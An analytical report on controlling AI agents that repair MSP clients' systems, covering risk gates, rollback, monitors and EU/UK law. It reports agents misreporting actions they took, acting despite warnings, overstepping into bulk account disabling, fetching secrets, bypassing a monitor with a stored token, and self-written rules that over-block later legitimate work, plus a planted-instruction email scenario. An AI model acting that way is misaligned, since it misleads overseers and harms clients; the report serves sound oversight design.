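Dai and colleagues count it as a success when the system escalates a fault and a person fixes it. That is reasonable for judging the whole service, because the customer gets a working system either way, but it is much less useful for judging how well the software repairs things.

If people solve 95% of the escalated cases and each decision counts equally, they contribute 34.7 of the 78.6 percentage points. The other 43.9 come from the 63.5% of decisions that the system did not escalate, so its success rate on those would be about 69%. If people solve every escalated case, that rate falls to 66%. Both rates are below the ungated model's 72.4%, which also includes the difficult cases.

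Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of similar systems, that a system can raise its apparent accuracy by attempting only easy incidents or by passing unresolved work to operators. They recommend reporting how many cases were eligible and how many the system attempted. An MSP should ask for both the success rate of the repairs the software executed by itself and the hours its technicians spent on the rest.

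The number of bad repairs depends on which decisions the false remediation rate covers. Out of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 11.2% means 112 bad repairs if it covers all of them. If it covers only executed repairs, the number is at most 71, because the system escalated 365 decisions. Either number would be far too high for most MSPs. The faults were deliberately difficult, so the rate doesn't predict how often simple repairs such as spooler restarts would go wrong, but it doesn't support letting such a system repair clients' servers without approval.

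### A budget that the system exceeded

The false remediation rate of 11.2% is also above the 10% budget. Dai and colleagues tried other budgets, and the rate was again over the limit at 5%.

| Budget | Escalated | Success | False remediation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.2% | 80.3% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 78.6% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 76.8% | 16.2% |

Lowering the budget therefore reliably makes the system more careful, but the actual rate can differ from the budget because a policy can satisfy the limit on the records it learned from and still break it on new faults. To get 10% in this experiment, an operator would probably have had to set the budget at about 8%. An MSP could find its own correction only by measuring results, and it shouldn't guarantee the budgeted rate in a client's contract.

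Moving from the loosest budget in the table to the strictest adds 298 escalations and 35 successes per 1,000 decisions. If the false remediation rate covers all decisions, the strictest budget also prevents 84 bad repairs, or one for every three or four extra escalations. Those escalations are worthwhile when a bad repair takes down a server, but not when it only means clearing a queue twice.

### Busy staff, simulated decisions and resettable damage

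Because reviewers have limited time, the gate escalates fewer decisions when the on-call staff are busy. At a load of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it escalated 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for a fixed threshold. At 0.8, it escalated 2.8%, compared with 7.2%. This reserves reviewers' attention for the most doubtful cases, and the risk limits still reject dangerous repairs.

But on-call staff are often busy because something large has gone wrong. If a faulty update breaks PCs at 15 clients, technicians get busier just as the faults become unfamiliar. A system that then escalates fewer than 3% of its decisions would be relying heavily on its risk scores. An MSP should check the false remediation rate separately for busy periods, and it could make the system wait or do nothing in cases it would have escalated if staff were less busy.

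Dai and colleagues designed the method to learn from an organisation's past incidents, but they trained it on simulated decisions. Real technicians skip steps, try two things at once, and forget to write down which one helped. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would learn from their records.

Each action also ran in a copy of the system that the researchers could reset, so no damage was permanent. They could count restarts that failed to fix the fault, but they couldn't measure the harm from a lost order or an angry customer. Resetting also removes slow damage, such as the disabled backup service in the previous section. Using a copy is still a sensible way to run thousands of trials, and it would be irresponsible to test a new gate on live payments.

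Zhao and colleagues place tests with injected faults on the second-lowest of their five grades of evidence, just above an untested design. Such tests can show that one method is more accurate than another, but not how either copes with naturally occurring faults, which may develop gradually or overlap. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, only two made changes by themselves, and neither had a controlled comparison in production. The only such comparison they found anywhere was of Narya, an older system that takes preventive action on virtual machines. It ran for 15 months with a small set of permitted actions.

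### When the diagnosis is wrong

The main results appear to assume that the true cause of each fault is known. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of wrong diagnoses by replacing the true cause with a random one in some test cases. With 10% of causes wrong, the system's false remediation rate rose from 11.2% to 12.8%. With 30% wrong, it rose to 15.1% and the success rate fell to 74.8%. That false remediation rate was still lower than the runbook's 18.3% with correct causes.

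This is one of the more encouraging results, because the risk limits don't depend entirely on the diagnosis. For example, deleting data is hard to undo whatever caused the fault. But a random cause may be easier to detect than a plausible mistake. If a technician's notes wrongly blame the printer driver, the past incidents the system retrieves may well support the same wrong answer.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair either. In *SREGym* (2026), a live test of AI agents on failing cloud systems, agents that had found the right cause fixed the fault 68 to 89% of the time. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they still fixed it 22 to 62% of the time, sometimes by applying a familiar fix to a familiar symptom. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the problem.

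The fixed list of repairs may also have made the task easier. *E2E-REME* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the same Train Ticket system but told language models which service had failed and how, then had them write the whole repair script. None of nine general models repaired more than 48% of the faults, even at the easiest level, although a smaller model trained for the job repaired 71 to 83%. The gap between the general models' results and the ungated method's 72.4% suggests that an approved list can help an agent succeed as well as limit what it can break. It doesn't measure how much the list helps, because Dai and colleagues used different faults and models.

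A list of 12 fixed actions leaves out much of an MSP's work. Dai and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover actions with variable inputs, such as returning software to a particular version. Restarting a service also has a variable input, the service to restart, so an MSP would have to list and score the restart of each service as a separate action.

### Could the language model decide for itself?

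A separate gate would be unnecessary if language models could already tell when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model passed a pair only if it acted on the task without the change and held back on the task with it, so a model that always acted or always refused scored zero.

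The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of the pairs. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only involved giving information, so they were no more careful when a mistake would have altered a system. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the work, the model had already received the warning from a tool and went ahead anyway.

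In 115 runs, an agent took the action and then told the user it had not. An MSP that relied on the agent's message would believe a server was untouched when the agent had just restarted it.

Liu and colleagues tested models that were available by May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may do better, but strong performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that they will, because among the models tested, skill at completing tasks was a poor predictor of skill at knowing when not to act. That supports putting the gate in the execution layer, where it applies to whichever model the vendor installs next.

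A gate can be much simpler than the one Dai and colleagues trained. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compare the cost of escalating (c) with the cost of a wrong action (w). Under their rule, the software should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 - c/w.

Suppose an escalation takes ten minutes of a technician's time. If wrongly clearing a cache wastes 20 minutes, the threshold for acting is 1 - 10/20, or 50%. If wrongly restarting a database wastes eight hours, the threshold is 1 - 10/480, or about 98%. With a 70% chance of success for both, the software should clear the cache and escalate the restart. This rule gives the same answer as the three risk scores because the time lost to a mistake already reflects how far it spreads and how hard it is to undo.

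The rule works only if the probability is accurate. If a model reports 99% confidence in repairs that succeed 80% of the time, the rule will wrongly let it restart the database. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, and found them overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The models also differed greatly in when they escalated: one would act when its accuracy was little better than 50%, while others would escalate even at 90%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

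Separate risk limits give some protection against this, since a limit on irreversibility applies however confident the model is. The cost rule requires the MSP to state how much a mistake would cost, which a score of 0.75 does not. An MSP could use the limits to exclude dangerous repairs and the cost rule to choose among the rest.

### What an MSP with many small clients would lack

The experiment used 8,320 records from one system with 11 types of fault, an average of about 756 per type. An MSP that makes 1,000 repairs a week would collect that many in a little over eight weeks. But if the repairs are spread evenly over 40 clients, each client produces 25 a week. Collecting 8,320 records from one client would then take more than six years, and by then the client would have replaced most of its computers.

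The MSP could combine the records of all its clients, which would work for faults that look the same everywhere, such as a hung print spooler. For anything that depends on a client's own setup, such as Hill Street Dental's X-ray program, the combined records can mislead unless they also note which software each PC runs.

Serious repairs are rarer still. Even if the MSP has restarted one kind of server 100 times without harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%. A system that treats a lack of past cases as uncertainty, as this one does, would have to escalate most server faults at small clients. Escalating them would be correct, but it would leave the software with the easy repairs that scripts already handle.

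The MSP would also lack a good map of how the client's systems depend on each other. Such maps are incomplete even in the laboratory. *TORAI* (2026) describes a version of Train Ticket in which 37 of the 64 services had no tracing, the records that show which service called which. A small office has nothing like tracing, so nobody may know that the payroll program reads a file on the receptionist's PC until someone restarts that PC on payday and the payroll run fails.

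An MSP would also have more trouble telling which past repairs were good. The researchers could check whether the booking system worked again after each repair, but an MSP's tickets mostly show whether someone closed them. A system that learns from those tickets would count the deleted print queue in the Robin example as a success and become more willing to repeat it. Tickets also can't show what would have happened if the technician had waited, so the system would have little evidence of when doing nothing would have been enough.

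An RMM vendor is better placed to train such a gate because it can see the same faults at thousands of MSPs. It could also build test machines, break them on purpose and try each repair. It would still know little about one practice's X-ray program, and it would need permission to learn from clients' data. The vendor might supply the initial scores and let each MSP tighten the limits for particular clients and machines.

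An MSP without such a product can still make its agent pause for specific reasons. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that an agent should stop before an action if a stated condition for that action isn't met, regardless of the model's confidence. Depending on what is missing, the agent then asks the user, runs a limited check, or hands the case to a person, and it records which condition failed and how it responded.

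The conditions for restarting a domain controller might be that a second controller is answering sign-ins, that last night's backup succeeded and that the client's office is closed. Software can check all of these without any training data. If the backup failed, the software can run another backup and check again. If there is no second controller, it escalates. For Hill Street's PCs, the MSP could add a condition that no X-ray is in progress, but only if a technician knows about the program and has written it down.

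## Experiments on undoing and blocking an agent's changes

Dai and colleagues tested risk limits that determine whether a repair should start. Some bad repairs will get past any such limit, so an MSP also needs a way to reverse them, or to block a dangerous command just before it runs. Researchers have tested systems for both, mostly on cloud services in test environments. Undoing changes worked best on platforms that already kept an exact description of their own settings. Small clients' offices mostly lack such a description.

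### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a system of four AI agents that repairs cloud services without human intervention. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third carries out the repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. Ordinary program code, not a language model, controls the order in which they run. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

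The system's main rule is that a failed attempt must leave the service no worse than before. To apply it, the software needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity µ of a state s as a weighted sum:

µ(s) = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are all positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

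The software records the state of the system as a checkpoint, runs up to 20 commands, and measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. If the severity is higher, the undo agent restores the checkpoint. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so the software keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Both upgrades raise the severity at first, so the software can't judge a repair until the repair is finished.

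Every attempt therefore ends at or below the severity at which it started, so no number of attempts can leave the service worse than it was at the outset. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt has a limited length, and that undo restores the old state exactly. It covers only the states between attempts, so it doesn't protect customers who use the service while the severity climbs to 30.

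To undo several changes, the software keeps a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. Each entry holds the earlier state of whatever the agent changed. If the agent edited a setting twice and the software reversed the older edit first, it would restore the original value and then overwrite it with the value from between the two edits.

STRATUS works on Kubernetes, a platform for running cloud services. Kubernetes keeps a description of how the system should be configured and adjusts the system until it matches, so undoing a change mostly means giving it the old description. A Windows PC has no single description like this. An installer may change files and settings in dozens of places, and removing the program doesn't necessarily restore them all.

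### Commands that STRATUS forbids

STRATUS allows only actions that it can undo. It can make some destructive actions reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. An MSP's script for fixing a stuck print queue could similarly move the waiting jobs to another folder, so that a technician can put them back.

The agent still can't delete a namespace, the area of a Kubernetes system that may hold all the parts of an application. It also can't open an interactive session, or join several commands in one line, because the software can check a single command fairly easily but not every combination that a model might write. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have left the system hanging. Where Kubernetes supports it, the agent does a dry run before executing a command. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules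 may miss some destructive commands, and that undo can be impractical for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent repaired 6. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while ITBench's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%.

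In tests with some of its parts removed, STRATUS repaired only 2 AIOpsLab problems when it had a single attempt and 3 when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Undo therefore accounted for most of its success there, because a second repair seldom worked on a system that the first had damaged. Undo also took time, and STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with less than 4 for the next best agent. It retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. On a live service, customers would have experienced each failed attempt.

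STRATUS repaired 9 problems on ITBench whether or not it could undo its changes. In eight of them, the fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected part, because the tool that created the fault didn't recognise the restarted copy. A restart usually doesn't fix a wrong setting, because the machine starts again with the same setting.

The tests' standard for a successful repair is also fairly low. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer test of repair agents, ITBench mainly checks whether the alerts have stopped, and AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards.

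These results are now out of date, as is the 11.4% of reliability scenarios that agents resolved when *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) introduced the collection. The best version of STRATUS used a GPT-4o release from August 2024, and much stronger models have come out since.

The newest ITBench scores come from a different test, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). The leading models scored below 50% when it appeared in May. Its 59 tasks require a model to find the cause of a fault but not to repair it, so this result can't be compared with STRATUS's 50%. Models released since May may well do better.

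### When the confirmation gets lost

Before software can undo a change, it has to determine whether the change happened. A server may carry out a command and then lose its connection before replying. The agent then receives an error and repeats the command, although the first attempt worked.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models could recover when the confirmation of a change was missing. The models were given 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database, and each trial ran twice from the same starting point, once normally and once without the confirmation. The models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but in the trials where they succeeded normally, they recovered from the missing confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried made the same change twice in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar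 gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. On the three tasks where the server supported such keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated a change. But across all 12 tasks, the keys lowered the duplication rate only to 45.4%, because most servers did not support them. The keys also failed when the fault occurred partway through a multi-step change.

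An MSP's execution layer should check a system's current state before it repeats a command. Setting a folder's permission to "read only" again does no harm, but a second password reset may leave the employee with a temporary password that no longer works.

### A monitor that checks whether an approval is still valid

Blocking matters most for actions that no software can undo. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) presents a monitor that holds an agent's command while checking it against the history of events. In the main example, a destructive repair can run only if an approval arrived within the last six steps and the system completed a checkpoint within the last three. The approval must come from a trusted function in the application, so a statement by the model that somebody approved the repair does not count.

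Ferrando chose six and three for illustration. The steps are events, such as an attempted or completed command, not minutes. If the agent stalls on Friday evening one step after receiving approval, the approval will still be one step old on Monday. Ferrando notes that a limit in real time would need a monitor that reads timestamps. An MSP would probably want this, along with a rule that cancels an approval when circumstances change. For example, permission to restart a server could lapse after 30 minutes, or as soon as somebody signs in to it.

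Ferrando combined this monitor with another that checked the contents and destinations of outgoing reports, then tested them on 34 scripted requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six and allowed all 28 safe ones. The test shows that the two can work together, though Ferrando wrote the requests to fit the rules.

The example with a language model is much smaller. A small model ran once in each of four situations: a proper repair, a repair without approval, a repair with an outdated approval, and a report containing a secret. The monitor responded correctly each time. Four runs are too few to estimate how often a model attempts something unsafe or how often the monitor would miss it, and Ferrando doesn't claim to do so.

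In another test, closer to an MSP's work, the monitor had to check that an approval belonged to the same incident as the report an agent wanted to send. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. An MSP's approvals also need to name the client, or a manager's permission to delete a mailbox at one company could be accepted for a mailbox at another. When the monitor instead had only part of the history, it missed the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports.

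Ferrando proves that the monitor prevents every unsafe effect if all commands pass through it one at a time, its rules are correct, and a monitor failure blocks the command. An agent that finds another route to the server, perhaps with a token in an old file, bypasses the monitor.

### AIR: repairing the agent's own mistake

Some harmful actions will get past a monitor because nobody wrote a rule against them. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) therefore tests a system that responds after an agent makes a mistake. People write its response rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident, and how to repair it.

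In one example, a coding agent has to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. It copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. When the check finds the copy, the agent deletes it, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. The model then writes a new rule that blocks future plans to copy system files into users' folders.

Using GPT-5, Xiao and colleagues tested a coding agent, an agent in a simulated household and a web-browsing agent. They reported success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing their return. However, the repair rate leaves out incidents that the agent couldn't reverse. For the coding agent, this excluded 18 of 25 kinds of incident, including publishing sensitive files and deleting them. Its tests produced 567 incidents, and the repair rate covers only 122 of them (22%), all of which the agent repaired.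 Leaving out irreversible incidents is a fair way to judge the repair method, but an MSP's client would still be left with the damage they caused.

To test prevention, Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times and let the system add or improve rules after each round.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
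| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The coding agent ended with only nine rules, so some must have prevented several incidents each. But the system had already seen these tasks, so the results don't show how well its rules would work on unfamiliar ones.

Repairs also went better when people had written the instructions in advance. The browser agent's success rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6% when it had to work out its own repair. An MSP should therefore write a script's undo steps when it approves the script, while someone has time to think about them.

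The checks made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. They produced no false reports of incidents in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35. This result doesn't cover legitimate work that the model's new rules might block later. At an MSP, for example, an agent that disables a backup service by mistake may write a rule against disabling any service, which could then block a security fix at another client. A technician should review each new rule before it applies beyond the client where the mistake happened.

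### "Zero critical incidents" on a very large network

The systems above ran in tests, but *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes AI agents repairing the live network of a major cloud provider with millions of customers. Malik works on networking for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

Before changing a device, the software saves its configuration and checks that other devices can take over if the repair fails. It then monitors the network for a set period and automatically restores the old configuration if the network gets worse. For each kind of incident separately, an agent begins by giving advice, then acts with approval, and may eventually act alone. If the agent's failure rate rises, the software takes away some of that independence.

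Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents involving well-understood failures, in minutes instead of hours. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases. No action affected more than the software had predicted, and there were "zero critical incidents".

This is a notable claim for a live network, but Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, repairs or devices. Malik says the trial lasted "multiple months" and rollbacks followed a "small percentage" of attempts, but doesn't define a critical incident or say what share of all incidents were well understood. The 5% covers unnecessary repairs, and Malik gives no separate figure for wrong repairs of real faults.

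The most important missing figure is the number of repairs. If the agents made 300 repairs without a critical incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 300,000 repairs without one, it would probably be below 0.001%. For an MSP that makes 1,000 repairs a week, a 1% rate would mean ten critical incidents a week, while a 0.001% rate would mean about one every two years.

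A large network also has spare equipment, while Hill Street Dental may have only one router. If an agent's change cuts the practice off from the internet, the MSP can't send the command to undo it. Some routers can automatically return to the old configuration unless somebody confirms the new one within a few minutes. An MSP should turn that feature on before it lets an agent change a router remotely.

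Bilal and colleagues found much thinner evidence for agents that change systems than for agents that diagnose faults, and they call this a "capability-assurance gap". On that reading, the limited studies so far don't support letting agents operate broadly without supervision. Malik's account is some evidence that agents can repair familiar faults unattended in one well-equipped network, but without the counts it can't support much more. In November, the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likewise found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

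### Undoing a change to access rights

An ordinary request at Hill Street Dental shows what an MSP would have to add. The receptionists are taking over insurance claims and need to save files in the Claims folder, which is next to Payroll inside the Finance folder. The practice manager approves access to Claims for the Reception group, but the agent gives the group access to all of Finance.

| Time | Step | What the execution layer does |
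|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Snapshot | Saves the access lists of Finance and its subfolders, and the list of members in Reception |
| 10:02 | Change | Adds an entry that lets Reception read and change files in Finance |
| 10:03 | Check | Uses a test account in Reception. It can save a file in Claims, as it should, but it can also open Payroll |
| 10:04 | Undo | Removes the new entry from Finance |
| 10:05 | Second check | Confirms that the test account can't open Payroll and that the access lists match the snapshot |

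The test on Payroll is the most important because it checks whether the repair gave the group too much access. It is natural to check only that a repair fixed what was broken, and the agent would have passed that check because the receptionists could save their claims. A severity score like the one in STRATUS would probably have fallen too, because giving people too much access stops their complaints and rarely sets off an alert. The execution layer therefore has to test that the group still can't access folders it shouldn't, and somebody has to tell it which folders those are.

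Undoing the change becomes harder with time. If the software had tested only Claims, the mistake might have gone unnoticed until 3 p.m. By then a technician might have given the practice's new accountant access to Finance, and restoring the whole access list from 10:00 would remove the accountant as well. The software should remove only the entry that the agent added. If somebody has edited that entry since, it should send the case to a technician instead. STRATUS avoids this conflict by letting only one agent make changes at a time, but an MSP can't keep its own technicians out of a client's server all day.

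A receptionist who already has a payroll file open may be able to keep reading it after the permission is removed, so the software also has to close open files. Undoing the change also brings back the original problem, because the receptionists again can't access Claims. The agent should then propose the narrower change or escalate.

Even when agents find the right solution, they often leave related systems or records unfinished, according to Atomicwork (2026), which sells AI for IT service desks. In its test of 89 service-desk tasks, including managing access rights, the best model completed 50.56%.

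### What undo can't restore

Between 10:02 and 3 p.m., any receptionist could have read what colleagues earn. Removing the permission stops further access, but anyone who has already read the salaries still knows them. If the practice had turned on logging for file access, the MSP could find out who had opened the files. It would need to tell the practice manager either way.

Emails also can't be undone once they reach another company. If the agent had sent a payroll file to an insurer along with a claim, the MSP could only ask the insurer to delete it. A correction helps when a message contains a wrong instruction, but some people will have acted on the first message before they read the second. An execution layer can prevent some of these problems by holding outgoing messages until it has checked the change they announce.

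Lost working hours don't appear in a comparison of the system before the change and after the rollback. If the agent had mistakenly removed access and kept six people from working for five hours, the practice would have lost 30 hours of work, even if undoing the change took two seconds. An MSP that records only whether its rollbacks succeeded would count this rollback as a success. It should also record how long the bad change was in place and how many people it affected.

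Undoing an agent's change can erase data written since the snapshot. Removing one permission keeps the 12 claims that the receptionists saved that day, but restoring the whole server to its 10:00 state would erase them and everything else saved after 10:00. With a nightly backup, the practice could lose most of a working day's data, and PocketOS at first had only a three-month-old copy to restore. Before restoring a server, the MSP should therefore copy its current state, including any faults, to another disk so that someone can retrieve the new files afterwards.

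## European and British law on managed service providers: who answers for an agent's change

When an AI agent makes a bad change, a client's staff can lose hours of work that undoing the change won't recover. EU law regulates how larger MSPs handle changes, accounts and incidents, and a similar British bill is close to becoming law, but neither sets out who pays for an agent's mistakes. That depends mostly on the contracts between the client, the MSP, the agent's vendor and the maker of its model.

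### Which MSPs the EU covers

NIS2, an EU directive from December 2022, imposes cybersecurity duties on organisations in important sectors, generally medium-sized or larger ones. Its definition of an MSP, given in Springlex's *Significant incidents with regard to managed service providers* (2024), includes any company that installs, manages, operates or maintains IT systems for others, on site or remotely. A company that restarts clients' print spoolers through an RMM fits this definition whether a technician or an AI agent chooses the restart.

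A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. France's National Assembly passed its version on first reading on 17 November 2026, two years behind schedule, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). A joint committee of both chambers still has to consider it. The bill caps fines at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential" organisations, and at €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones.

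The detailed rules for MSPs are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which applies directly in every member state and was still in force in July 2026. Some of these rules are worded as if a person acts or decides, while others apply equally to software.

| Subject | What an MSP must do | Person or software? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Document them, and test and assess them first as its risk assessment requires | Either |
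| Access rights | Have the "relevant persons" authorise access | A person authorises it, but software may hold it |
| Identity | Link each user's identity to a single person | Assumes a person |
| Staff | Check backgrounds where the role requires it | Assumes a person |
| Logs | Record what administrative accounts do, where appropriate | Either |
| Remaining risks | Have management or another accountable person accept them | A person |

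### Changes, accounts and logs

The rule on changes doesn't require a person to approve each one. An MSP could assess a type of repair once, put it on an approved list and let software check the conditions each time. This is harder to do for an agent that writes its own commands, because nobody has assessed them in advance. A gate that scores each action before it runs might count as an assessment, but the regulation doesn't settle this. In an emergency, an MSP may depart from its normal procedure if it records the result and the reason.

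Most of the rules concern the MSP's own systems, which clearly include its RMM and the agent's settings. It is less clear whether the rules cover every change on a client's server. An MSP that uses the same procedure for changes to its own systems and to clients' servers avoids having to argue after an accident about whether the rules applied.

The European Commission requires MSPs to apply least privilege and separation of duties when they grant access. It also tells them to let service providers connect only after an authorisation request and for a set period, such as the length of a maintenance job. An agent that a vendor runs from its own cloud with a permanent connection to the MSP's RMM seems to fit this rule poorly.

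The regulation defines "users" as natural and legal persons, meaning people and organisations, so an AI agent is not a user. But it also requires unique identities for systems, so the most natural reading is that the agent gets its own account as a piece of software. The identity rule doesn't then require the MSP to link that account to a person. An MSP could comply and still have a log that doesn't show who is responsible for the agent, so it should record an owner for each agent anyway.

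The logs should also cover changes to user accounts, changes to critical settings and backups, and any pause in logging. The MSP must back up the logs and protect them from alteration. The list doesn't include the evidence an agent had or the rule it followed, both of which the MSP would need to explain a mistake.

### When an MSP must report an outage

An MSP must report an incident to the authorities if it meets any one of several thresholds. The main ones are these:

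| What happened | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A managed service was completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes |
| A managed service was slow or partly unavailable | More than one hour, for more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Someone or something compromised the service's data, and the MSP suspects malice | Any number of users |
| The same, without suspected malice | More than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |
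| The MSP lost money directly, or could have | More than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower |
| The incident harmed people, or could have | Death or considerable damage to health |

NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. The first two deadlines run from the moment the MSP is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a significant incident has happened. The planned effects of scheduled maintenance don't count as significant incidents, but this exemption doesn't cover an unplanned lockout that an agent causes during a maintenance window.

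Small incidents also count as one significant incident if at least two with the same apparent cause occur within six months and their combined cost passes the financial threshold. MSPs have to check for this every quarter. The rule is relevant to an AI agent that repeats one mistake at many clients, but only the costs are added together. Twenty low-cost lockouts at 20 clients on 20 different nights might never require a report, even if together they affected far more than 5% of users.

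### The British bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill reached Parliament in November 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, called it the most significant reform of British cybersecurity law in nearly a decade. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, managed service providers' duties will start only when ministers make further regulations (UK government, *Summary of the Bill*).

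The bill covers medium and large MSPs. ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs* describes these as firms with at least 50 employees and a turnover above €10 million, and estimates that there are about 1,100 of them. That is roughly 9% of the 12,867 MSPs that Frontier Economics counted, although the two figures may use different definitions. Most British MSPs, including many that serve dental practices and accounting firms, would therefore have no duties under the bill.

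Under the bill, larger MSPs will have to register with the Information Commission, take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents, with an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. They will also have to notify customers who have probably been harmed by an incident. The existing regulations, which the bill extends to MSPs, cover human error and equipment failure as well as attacks. An agent's mistake could therefore presumably count as an incident if its effects were serious enough.

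Members of both houses tried to make the bill address AI directly. In February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports state whether a new kind of failure involved autonomous systems (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Two peers later proposed adding AI products to the bill's definition of digital services, to find out whether the bill already covered AI agents and language models. Their amendment is in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* papers.

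The Lords added a clause on AI agents. According to *Cyber security*, Miller's opinion article for LBC, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. An MSP that lets an agent work alone at night could make that argument, since it never assigned anyone to watch. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter.

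Miller also wants companies to report near misses. At his firm, HelmGuard, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the firm's defences stopped it. Under the bill, reporting such an event would be voluntary at most. In October, the government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any duty to report them might fall only on operators of essential services and leave out AI companies.

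In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to limit what AI agents can access, monitor their activity, keep active human oversight and retain the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Active oversight doesn't necessarily mean approving every change, but when an agent works at 1 a.m., somebody on call should at least receive its alerts and be able to stop it. The advice isn't binding, though a regulator could well refer to it when judging whether an MSP's security was proportionate. The centre is also working with the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

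### Fifty accounts disabled overnight

The MSP with 40 clients in earlier examples would probably be too small for either law to cover, so suppose a larger one in the EU has 80 employees, a turnover of €12 million and 200 clients with 50 staff each. It uses a platform vendor's AI agent, which runs on another company's model.

The office manager of one client, an accounting firm, emails the MSP a staff list with three names highlighted in yellow and asks it to disable the accounts of those three people, who have left. The agent receives the text without the highlighting and disables all 50 accounts at 1 a.m. Nobody at the firm can sign in at 8, and a technician restores the accounts by 10. Two days earlier, the vendor had switched the agent to a newer model.

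The lockout counts as nine hours long, because the European Commission measures from the start of the disruption to the recovery, regardless of office hours. But the MSP probably doesn't have to report it, because the threshold is "more than 5%" of users. The Commission counts each business customer and the people associated with it as users, so the firm and its staff are 51 of the MSP's 10,200 users, or 0.5%. If the agent had done the same at ten clients of this size that night, the share would be exactly 5%, still too low to report, but an eleventh would make the incident reportable.

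That calculation assumes that managing accounts is part of the service. If the MSP sold only a help desk, and the help desk worked all night, the MSP could argue that none of its own services was limited.

The answer could also change if an outsider had planted an instruction in the email. The agent's changes to the account records would then result from a suspected malicious action, and the MSP might have to report them even if they affected only one client. The MSP therefore needs to find out quickly why the agent acted, which requires a copy of the text the model received.

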